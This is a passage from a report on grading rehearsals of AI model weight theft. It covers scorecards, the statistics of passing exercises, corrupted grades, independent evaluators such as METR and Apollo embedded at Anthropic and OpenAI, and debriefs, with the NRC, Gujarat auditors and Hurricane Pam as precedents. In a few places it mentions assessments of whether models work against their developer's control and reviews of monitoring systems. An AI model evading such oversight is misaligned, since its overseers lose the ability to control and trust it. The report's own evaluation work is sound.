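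It isn't clear how well the score predicts performance in a real emergency. When the NRC tested it on data from 70 plants, the plants with poor scores were generally those where the agency already thought emergency preparedness was getting worse. This shows that the score matches inspectors' judgment, which may have the same blind spots. Serious accidents are too rare to provide a better check, and AI developers will have the same problem with thefts of weights.

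### A scorecard for the Sunday theft

The Sunday scenario shows what a scorecard for an AI developer might look like. At 2:10 a.m., the thief starts copying one terabyte at 100 megabytes a second. The alert sounds at 3:00, and proof of the theft appears at 4:10. Before the exercise, the planner writes ten criteria and marks one as critical, which means the team fails the exercise if it misses that one.

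The critical criterion is that less than 500 gigabytes leaves the company, which gives the staff until 3:33 to stop the transfer. A limit of 250 gigabytes would be safer, since a quarter of the weights might already be dangerous, but no team could meet it because the thief passes that point at about 2:52, before the alert.

The planner must also check that the time limits fit together. A decision by 3:20 and a cut-off within ten minutes would stop the transfer by 3:30, with 480 gigabytes already transferred. The table applies the criteria to the imagined team that gave the order at 3:50 and stopped the transfer at 4:05.

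| Criterion | Evidence | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer opens an incident within 10 minutes of the alert | Incident log | Opened it at 3:10 | Met |
| Engineer calls someone who may order a disconnection within 15 minutes of the alert | Call record | Called at 3:15 | Met |
| That person decides within 20 minutes of the alert | Call record | Decided at 3:50 | Missed |
| Transfer stops within 10 minutes of the order | Network log | Stopped it after 15 minutes | Missed |
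| The order does not wait for proof of theft | Chat and call records | Gave the order 20 minutes before the proof | Met |
| Hospitals keep their service | Service monitor | Blocked only the outgoing transfer | Met |
| Staff give the event the highest severity rating within 45 minutes of the alert | Incident log | Did so at 3:35 | Met |
| First briefing to executives separates facts from guesses | Written briefing | Listed them separately | Met |
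| Duty officer receives a request to call the police within an hour of the alert, naming the right server | Call record | Asked at 3:55, with the right name | Met |
| **Critical:** less than 500 gigabytes leaves | Network log | Lost 690 gigabytes | Missed |

The team fails the exercise, and the other rows help explain why. It would still have lost 510 gigabytes with a decision at 3:20 and the same slow cut-off, or 660 gigabytes with a faster cut-off and the same late decision. To pass next time, the team has to decide earlier and complete the cut-off faster.

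Every row relies on a record that someone else can check. "The team communicated well" would be a poor criterion, because two evaluators could watch the same call and disagree. The NRC rejected the share of drill objectives met as an indicator because sites wrote different numbers of objectives and judging whether they had met one was subjective. It also decided against counting training sessions, because completing a course does not ensure good performance.

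### Why an average misleads

The imagined team met seven of its ten criteria, or 70 percent. If ratings range from four points for a P to one for a U, and the team gets a P for each criterion it met and a U for each it missed, its average is 3.1, which is closest to "performed with some challenges". Yet the thief has more than two-thirds of the company's best model. The clear briefing to executives and the prompt request for the police were useful, but neither recovers the stolen file.

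Averaging scores lets good performance on one step make up for bad performance on another, but a response to theft can fail because of a single step. Suppose a response has five steps that must all work, and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The average is 90 percent, but the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If four steps always work and one never does, the average is 80 percent and the chance of success is zero.

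A fast step can make up for a slow one, because all the steps share the same clock. If the engineer saves five minutes, the executive has five more minutes to decide. The critical criterion allows for this by measuring the total loss, so a team that misses an early deadline can still pass if it makes up the time later.

Under a critical criterion of 500 gigabytes, a loss of 501 is a failure and a loss of 499 is a success, though the difference would hardly matter to a thief. The company should therefore report the amount lost along with the verdict. If the loss falls from 690 gigabytes one year to 520 the next, the team has clearly improved, even though it failed both times.

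### How little a few passes prove

Suppose a developer passes three exercises in a row. If its response fails with probability *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent and comparable exercises is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Exercises, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
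|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A company that fails 63 percent of exercises would pass three in a row about once in 20 attempts. At one exercise a year, a developer would need 59 years without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to 5 percent. In practice it could never do so, because its staff, systems and attackers would have changed many times by then. Exercises with the same people and a similar scenario also aren't independent, so three passes are even weaker evidence than they would be if the exercises were independent.

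A developer can get more information from the same number of exercises by measuring the margin by which it passed. Stopping the transfer three times with 25 minutes to spare is better evidence than stopping it three times with one minute to spare. The developer can also frequently test steps that take little effort to test. A weekly phone test at a random hour gives 52 trials in a year, and if someone answers every time, the upper bound on that step's failure rate is about 6 percent. This would not show whether the person who answers makes a good decision.

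Failures are more informative than passes, because a single failure can reveal a fault that the company can fix, and a long run of them leaves little doubt that the defenses are weak. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The failure rate was 96 percent, with a plausible range of about 88 to 99 percent if the tests were independent and comparable. In one test, the equipment detected something and set off an alarm, but the screener who then searched the investigator missed a fake bomb taped to the investigator's back.

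The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners. The department's inspectors tested checkpoints again in 2017 and kept the exact results secret. When ABC News asked a source familiar with the results whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source said that was "in the ballpark". If so, screening had improved somewhat but was still very poor. Neither figure measures a real attacker's chance of success, since the investigators knew a lot about how checkpoints work. But the agency probably learned more from the tests than it would have if screeners had passed all 70, because so high a failure rate could hardly be bad luck.

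### How grades become corrupt

People who want good grades often have some control over them. In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly written test. Investigators looking into drug offences had found test answers on officers' phones. By the end of the month, the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, almost half of the base's launch crews, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it.

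Most of the officers who cheated probably could have passed without cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, and when the Air Force retested launch officers after the scandal broke, more than 95 percent passed. But commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100 percent. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores, and blamed a climate of fear about small mistakes. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base and moved to pass-or-fail grading for the monthly tests. The case shows that a perfect average can be weak evidence of ability when careers depend on the scores, but because these were written tests, it doesn't show how the crews would have performed in an exercise.

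An AI company could most easily improve its grade without breaking any rule by choosing an easier scenario. If the thief in the Sunday exercise copied at 1 megabyte a second instead of 100, the same team with the same delays would lose 6.9 gigabytes instead of 690 and pass the critical criterion. The company could then truthfully announce that it had stopped a simulated theft of its weights. Any published grade should therefore include the attacker's category, the copying speed and the amount of notice.

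The NRC reviews scenarios beforehand for this reason. A companion procedure, *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026), tells inspectors to check that the scenario is credible, challenging and reasonably different from those of the past two years. About 45 days before the exercise, inspectors meet the operator and confirm which actions will count towards the score. This makes it harder for the operator to decide afterwards that a failed action did not count.

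Some rehearsal is acceptable. The Oregon Department of Energy's *ODOE Activates Agency Operations Center for Annual Emergency Exercise* mentions that a graded exercise in March followed a "dress rehearsal" in February. Such practice can make people better at the job, but the NRC may ask a plant for another exercise if the same staff have recently practised most of the same scenario. The NRC also tells its resident inspectors not to sample drills that a plant puts on for outside observers, because staff may not act as they would in a real emergency.

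Controllers can hide a failure by prompting the people being tested. If a controller asks an engineer, "Are you sure you don't want to call anyone?", the engineer will probably call someone, and the evaluator will record a success. NRC inspectors look for such prompting and can treat the action as failed. Managers can also hide failures by leaving them out of the critique. The NRC requires operators to correct every weakness a critique identifies. This rule is sensible, but it gives managers a reason to leave weaknesses out, since each one recorded means more work. The inspectors' secret list helps counter this.

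A developer without a regulator can take similar precautions. Before each exercise, it can give the criteria, the scenario's settings and the list of scored actions to an evaluator whose pay does not depend on the result. Every exercise that starts should appear in the record, including those the control team stops early. If a technical fault spoils an exercise, the evaluator can mark it as indeterminate, as the NRC does with its mock assaults, but the developer should not be able to delete it from the record.

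### Whether grading does more harm than good

Some experienced organisers avoid grades. British and European regulators deliberately set no pass mark for simulated attacks on banks, and FEMA tells participants in tabletop exercises that nobody will be at fault. People who fear a bad grade may keep quiet about mistakes, follow the written plan even when it makes no sense, or avoid the difficult part of the exercise, so a company could earn excellent grades and learn very little.

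There is evidence that a low number of recorded errors can be a bad sign. In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-run units recorded more errors, not fewer as she had expected. She concluded that their staff were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason for caution about rewarding a security team for having few faults in its critique.

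Separating graded exercises from practice solves part of the problem. In practice exercises, which should be more common, staff can stop to ask questions, try an unusual approach and admit that they don't know where the emergency phone list is. Nobody outside the team needs to see the result. In the occasional graded exercise, staff work without help and the evaluator scores them. Staff may prepare for the graded exercises and neglect practice, which is another reason not to announce the dates of graded exercises in advance.

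The company can also grade only what people do during the exercise, not what they say about it afterwards, so that they have less reason to withhold honest answers. Logs record that the order came at 3:50, whether or not the executive admits to hesitating. The critique can then focus on why the decision took so long. The executive may explain that nobody knew the consequences of disconnecting the server, which no log would show.

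The NRC goes further by assessing candour too. An operator that performs badly still passes an important part of the inspection if it finds all its own faults, and one that performs well may fail that part if it overlooks a weakness. An AI developer could have its evaluator keep a private list of faults and report what share of them the company found for itself. This would reward openness, which grades usually discourage. A company might pad its self-critique with trivial faults to match the list, so the evaluator should count only serious ones.

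Individual grades are much harder to defend. The Sunday exercise tests an on-call rota, a monitoring tool and a policy about who may disconnect servers, and the engineer on duty controls none of them. The grade should therefore apply to the company and be left out of that engineer's performance review. Executives, however, can change the rota and the policy. Tying their bonuses to the grade would tempt them to have the exercise simulate a less capable thief, but a board could reasonably hold them responsible if the company fails the same criterion two years in a row.

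## Outside participants and the independence of evaluators

Outside organisations can either take part in a developer's exercise or observe and grade it. Those taking part, such as a cloud provider, a police force or a hospital, do what they would do in a real theft. No organisation should both take part and grade in the same exercise. For example, a cloud provider that took 40 minutes to answer the phone would be grading a delay it had caused. Irregular was in a similar position in 2026, when it investigated failures in test environments it had run.

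### Outsiders who play themselves

The control team can play the outsiders, and that may be good enough for a short exercise. But an employee who plays the cloud provider answers the phone at once, already knows which server is involved and never asks for proof of identity. The exercise then reflects only the company's assumptions about its provider. The real provider may have a night desk that can't disconnect anything, or a list of authorised callers that still includes someone who has left the company.

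| Participant | What the developer can learn only from the real one |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Whether its night staff can cut off one server, save the logs and accept an order from this caller |
| Police or intelligence agency | Which office takes the call, what it asks first, and whether it wants to watch the intruder for a while |
| AI security institute | Whether it can explain to other officials what the model could do without safeguards |
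| Rival developer | Whether it has seen the same intruder, and who there may say so |
| Customer, such as a hospital | Whether its fallback system works, and how long it can manage without the model |

Few exercises need all five. For the Sunday theft, the provider and one hospital would be enough, and each could take part by phone for an hour. Including rivals matters more when several companies share a supplier or an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise they were investigating the same agents.

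Every outsider who knows the date could leak it. One way to reduce this risk is to put the provider's head of security on the control team and tell nobody else at the provider. The exercise then tests the night staff of both companies, and the head of security can stop it if a real emergency comes up.

### What governments have rehearsed with AI companies

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and agencies defend themselves against hackers, held a tabletop exercise on an attack against an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, it was the first such exercise to bring federal officials and AI companies together. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with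 government and industry* (2024) lists participants including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and several security firms, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time. The most concrete result was a clearer list of contacts. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and the companies work out whom to contact in government. Apparently neither side had been sure before. Because it was a tabletop exercise, it could not test whether those people would answer at night.

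CISA held a second exercise that September at the offices of the AI company Scale AI in San Francisco, with a scenario set in the financial sector. The two exercises led to the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. The playbook has checklists of what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an attack or a newly found flaw, and explains what the agency will do with the information. Washington Technology reported that CISA had originally planned to test the playbook in an exercise after its release. The September exercise took place four months before the release, so it could improve the draft but not show whether companies would follow the finished version under time pressure.

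RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila organised exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who worked on the same problem from the government's side (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each of the three exercises, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the ministers' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer much use.

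The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They did not know how exposed their own power grids and government systems were. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks, and the developer had an interest in playing them down.

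These exercises were about misuse, but the competitor's release put the ministers in much the same position as a government after a theft of weights, when no company controls the model any more. A developer that reports such a theft may therefore reach an official who doesn't know whether it counts as a crisis and can't check the developer's claims. The developer should have evidence ready that the official can pass on to a technical agency.

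The reported players were all officials, so the sessions couldn't test whether a real developer would have given the ministers the information they wanted. CISA's exercises did include developers, but the public accounts contain no grades or list of faults. There seems to be no public account of a later exercise in which a frontier AI developer and a government rehearsed a theft of that developer's weights. A company could arrange a small one by asking a single official to take the call.

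### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid evaluators comes from factories. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. Roughly half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

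- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say in the choice;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- other technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

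We can't tell from the trial which of the changes mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. The audits went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant, and that threat probably explains much of the fall in emissions. The effect on the auditors is easier to apply to AI, because an evaluator who fails a developer can expect to be replaced, just as an auditor who reported the truth could expect the plant to hire somebody else the next year.

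OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment ever depends on the results. This rule is sensible and addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors can still hope for another contract. At the time, OpenAI also reviewed and approved what assessors published.

### Hiring an evaluator the company cannot dismiss

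Developers could copy the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a law. Several of them would pay into a fund that none of them runs. The fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove anyone with a conflict of interest, and draw a name for each exercise. Every evaluator would receive the same fee, and another evaluator would regrade one exercise in five, chosen at random. If an evaluator inflated five grades, the chance that none was regraded would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

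Regrading an exercise should be easier than rechecking a factory's emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so a technician has to return quickly, but the log that records when a transfer stopped will be the same in six months. The original evaluator should take a sealed copy of the logs on the night of the exercise, so that nobody can alter them afterwards. Readers of published results can also watch for figures clustered just below the limit, as they were in the auditors' reports. If a company's limit is 500 gigabytes and its exercises keep ending at 480 or 490, somebody should check how it measured the transfers.

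Few organisations are qualified to grade a response to weight theft, and some of these already work for several developers. If only three are available, choosing one at random does little to secure independence. A developer acting alone could more simply have its board appoint an evaluator for a non-renewable three-year term and commit the whole fee at the start. The evaluator could then give a bad grade in the first year without putting its fee or a renewal at risk. It should report to the board, not to the head of security, whose work is under test.

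It also helps when evaluators refuse payment, as some do. The research lab Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no money from OpenAI for its current work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and an evaluator with its own money can afford to lose a client. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. If the developer decides who comes in, what they see and whether they come back, it has much of the influence that the Gujarat plants had over their auditors.

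Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different question, because Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates. That interest doesn't make its judgments wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else recheck a sample of them. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

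### The assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, outside assessors had started working, or agreed to work, inside two frontier AI developers, where they could in principle also observe security exercises. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

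OpenAI announced its own programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves four AI research organisations, METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and OpenAI has agreed a separate scope with each.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
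| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type; perhaps monitoring later | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
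| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI engagements are short. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and its protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication. In the principles it published in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

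Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

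None of the announced terms covers observing incident response exercises. OpenAI's assessors study models, training and monitoring, so observing a rehearsed theft of weights is outside their agreed work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR's position at Anthropic is more promising because METR may report on incidents and practices, and observing an exercise would be a small extension of that role. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, but its main policy no longer lists a commitment to hold exercises.

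OpenAI's terms would also need changes before an assessor could grade the Sunday theft. Most of that scorecard relies on chat messages, call records and incident logs, and none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved, although it can ask for others. An engineer on call that weekend may not be on the approved list.

Apollo's rule on publishing what employees say would be the biggest obstacle. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an executive tells Apollo, "I waited because I thought the outage would cost me my job." Apollo couldn't prove that from logs, so OpenAI could keep the main finding of the exercise out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm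 something, which is better than silence, but readers still wouldn't know what the problem was.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and thinks this could discourage others. Before an exercise, a developer should tell staff in writing that they may answer any question the evaluator asks about it. METR has asked all developers to allow private staff interviews, and the days after an exercise are a good time for them.

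### Trade secrets

Developers worry that outsiders will take what they learn to a competitor. This fear is reasonable, since several evaluators work for more than one company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic gave it as the reason for withholding its model architecture from METR. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

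An evaluator needs far fewer secrets to grade an exercise than to assess a model. The evaluator needs to know when the transfer stopped and who gave the order, but not how the model works, and the testers can steal a dummy file. If the evaluator needs access to anything more sensitive, it can accept strict conditions, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied the two visiting researchers, who used OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

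OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. This goes too far for a graded exercise, because a reader couldn't tell a clean result from a censored one. METR's terms at Anthropic are better. The company can remove a server's name or a detail of the network, and METR can publicly object to the redaction without revealing what was removed. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer could likewise give its complete exercise reports to a board committee, so that at least one body that can question the executives has read everything.

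### Antitrust law

Lawyers become nervous when rivals meet in private, because competition law forbids companies to coordinate on matters such as prices. A joint exercise doesn't need to involve discussing such matters. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law exempted much of this sharing from antitrust law. Congress let that law lapse for some weeks in 2025 before renewing it for a short period, so lawyers should check its status before each exercise.

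The participants can safely compare the intruder's addresses and methods, but agreeing on which of them will postpone a product would be riskier under competition law. Sending everyone an agenda in advance and having a competition lawyer in the room to interrupt should be enough to prevent such an agreement.

Rivals can also learn from each other without meeting. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers each gave METR non-public information and received a private report. METR then wrote one public report on all of them, after each developer had approved what it could disclose. Using this process, an evaluator could run the same theft scenario at four companies and publish the common faults without saying which company had which.

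### Reports that reveal weaknesses

A critique of a failed exercise would be useful to a thief, and an evaluator's office may be an easier target than the developer's. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The simplest precaution is to keep the detailed report on the developer's computers and let the evaluator take away only the grades and a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would reveal any later change.

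Publication can wait for repairs, but not indefinitely. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software commonly give the maker 90 days before describing it publicly. A developer could accept the same limit for an exercise and get a longer delay only for a fault that takes months to fix, such as a badly divided network.

The company's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits than about theft. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. A graded failure could be useful evidence in a case like that. Commissioning the report through a law firm doesn't reliably protect it. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on the bank's data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. This worry has no complete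 answer, but a record of a fault and its prompt repair should do a company less harm in court than evidence that it never looked for faults.

### Security clearance

Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a developer's weights and how those groups work, but they can't share this with people who lack security clearance. Getting clearance can take many months, so an exercise that required it for the whole response team would probably never happen.

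Most of the team doesn't need access to classified information. The FBI and the National Security Agency took part in CISA's first exercise at Microsoft's offices alongside private companies and foreign officials, which suggests that a lot of the work can be unclassified. In the Sunday scenario, an agency can tell the engineer that it wants a particular server left running for two hours without saying why.

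A few cleared people on each side should be enough for the rest. An agency could read the draft scenario and say whether the attacker's methods are plausible, without explaining how it knows. During the exercise, it could brief one cleared executive and provide a short text to pass on to the others. The executive may then have to tell a sceptical engineer to leave a thief connected without being able to say why, and it would help both of them to have practised this before a real theft.

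## Critique afterwards and the correction of faults

The imagined team in the Sunday exercise lost 690 gigabytes largely because the order to stop the transfer came at 3:50, half an hour late. The engineer on call suspected a theft by 3:15 but had to wait for an executive with the authority to cut the server's network access. An evaluator can record that delay during the exercise, but removing its cause takes weeks, and many organisations never do it.

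### From a late order to a tested repair

The first debrief should start as soon as the control team reveals the exercise, while people still remember what they were thinking. It should last about 20 minutes, because everyone has been up since three. Each person explains what they knew at each point and what held them up. A facilitator who has no say in the grade takes notes and puts off any talk of remedies. The engineer might say, "I'd have cut it off at quarter past three if I'd been allowed to," but by Tuesday, after hearing the executive's version, may remember having been less sure.

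Over the next few days, the evaluator builds a timeline from the logs, call records and chat messages, and the facilitator adds what people said. They first have to check that the systems' clocks agree, because a four-minute error matters when the limit is 20 minutes.

| Time | Records | Explanation in the debrief |
|---|---|---|
| 3:10 | Engineer opens an incident | Had found no approved transfer |
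| 3:15 | Engineer calls the executive | Wanted to block the transfer at once |
| 3:22 | Executive asks in chat who uses the server | Nobody had a list of customers for each server |
| 3:40 | Customer manager mentions two hospital groups | Executive feared that a shutdown would harm patients |
| 3:50 | Executive orders a block on outgoing data only | A network engineer had just suggested it |
| 4:05 | Transfer stops | The engineer on call lacked the technical permission and had to find someone who had it |

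Everyone who took part should be able to correct the timeline before anyone interprets it. If two people remember a call differently, the timeline should include both versions.

If the company identifies only the mistake, that the executive decided too slowly, it will probably send the executive on a course. To find the cause, it has to ask why another competent executive would have done the same. In this case, the people who wrote the shutdown policy were thinking of ordinary outages, in which a half-hour wait for approval does little harm.

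The company can test a proposed cause with arithmetic. Suppose the engineer had ordered the block at 3:15 and the cut-off had still taken 15 minutes. The transfer would have stopped at 3:30, after 480 gigabytes, and the team would have passed with about three minutes to spare. Giving the engineer authority to order the block would have been enough to change the result, but the margin is so small that the company should speed up the cut-off too.

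The corrective action might read: "By April 30, the head of infrastructure will authorize the on-call engineer to block outgoing data for up to an hour, without approval, from any server that holds weights, and will give the on-call account the permission to do so." The account permission is easy to forget, but without it the engineer couldn't carry out the block. The action's owner must control both the policy and the permissions. Until April 30, an executive who can approve a block should be on every night shift with the engineer, much as a nuclear plant posts extra guards until it has rebuilt a barrier.

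In May, the control team sends a similar alert to a different engineer at another random hour and times the response. It should also test the alert with a genuine backup, because engineers with a new power may overuse it. A good engineer would look for an approval, block the transfer if they find none, and restore it quickly once somebody explains.

The head of infrastructure should not close the action, because the owner of an action is inclined to call the work finished when the new policy is published. The evaluator or an internal auditor can close it after seeing the retest results. If the retest fails, the action stays open under its original deadline so the delay remains visible.

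### What debriefs improve

There is good evidence that debriefs make people better at a task. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, most of them simulations and many in medicine. They measured the effect as a standardised difference:

**d = (average score with a debrief − average score without) ÷ standard deviation**

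The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person or team with a debrief did better than about 75 percent of those without one. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 25 percent, which matches the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile and does not mean that a team would stop a theft 25 percent sooner.

Three studies had unusually large effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54. The average was also lower in studies with objective measures (0.58) than in those that relied on subjective ratings (1.07). Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so some of the measured effect may have other causes. A later and larger analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), combined 61 studies and also found a positive average effect (0.79),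 though the two analyses probably share many studies.

Debriefs can be short and inexpensive. The sessions Tannenbaum and Cerasoli studied averaged 18 minutes, and longer ones were no more effective. Sessions with a facilitator had a much larger effect than those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples clearly lacked one. Boet, Bould and colleagues (2013), in *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education*, compared 40 operating-room teams and found no significant difference between those that debriefed themselves and those with an instructor. A developer that can't find a trained facilitator should hold the debrief anyway.

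Grading an exercise makes it harder to keep the debrief focused on learning and free of punishment. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if it met both conditions, and *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, likewise advises teams not to blame individuals. The evaluator can meet these conditions by grading only from the records of the exercise, not from what staff say in the debrief, provided that staff know this beforehand.

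The larger limitation is that these studies measured how well people performed a task after discussing it. The teams averaged about five members. Such a team can agree to call the executive sooner, but it can't rewrite the company's shutdown policy. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an organisation will make a repair that depends on people who didn't take part in the discussion.

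### The buses missing after Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 people, mostly federal, state and local officials, spent a week planning for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 storm flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 needing evacuation. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Far fewer people died than in the scenario, but the flooding, the overwhelmed hospitals and the stranded residents were much as the planners had expected.

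The planners had also seen that they would need buses. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, a follow-up workshop in late July 2005 called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. The participants judged their transport planning less than 10 percent complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government then arranged the buses. The workshop's timeline had assigned them to "Local/State/Federal" without specifying which level was responsible.

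During Katrina, rescue crews used a method from the Pam workshops to carry thousands of people to dry ground. Many of those people then waited there for days without food or water because no transport came.

The workshop on transport came too late to be much use. Officials had asked for more sessions soon after the first ones, but FEMA postponed one planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. That was about 1 percent of the $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck. The Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Louisiana should have given more thought to filling such gaps itself.

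Budget cuts had also narrowed the exercise. Senator Susan Collins said the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation before the storm and a breach of the levees, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). FEMA witnesses, however, said the exercise left out the evacuation because existing plans already covered it.

State and local officials argued that Pam's ideas had reduced the harm, and the Senate's investigators agreed that the exercise had improved the response. It helped most with search and medical triage, which the participants could largely carry out themselves, and least with work that required vehicles and contracts from somebody else. The research on debriefs shows the same limitation.

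### The unfinished lessons of Exercise Cygnus

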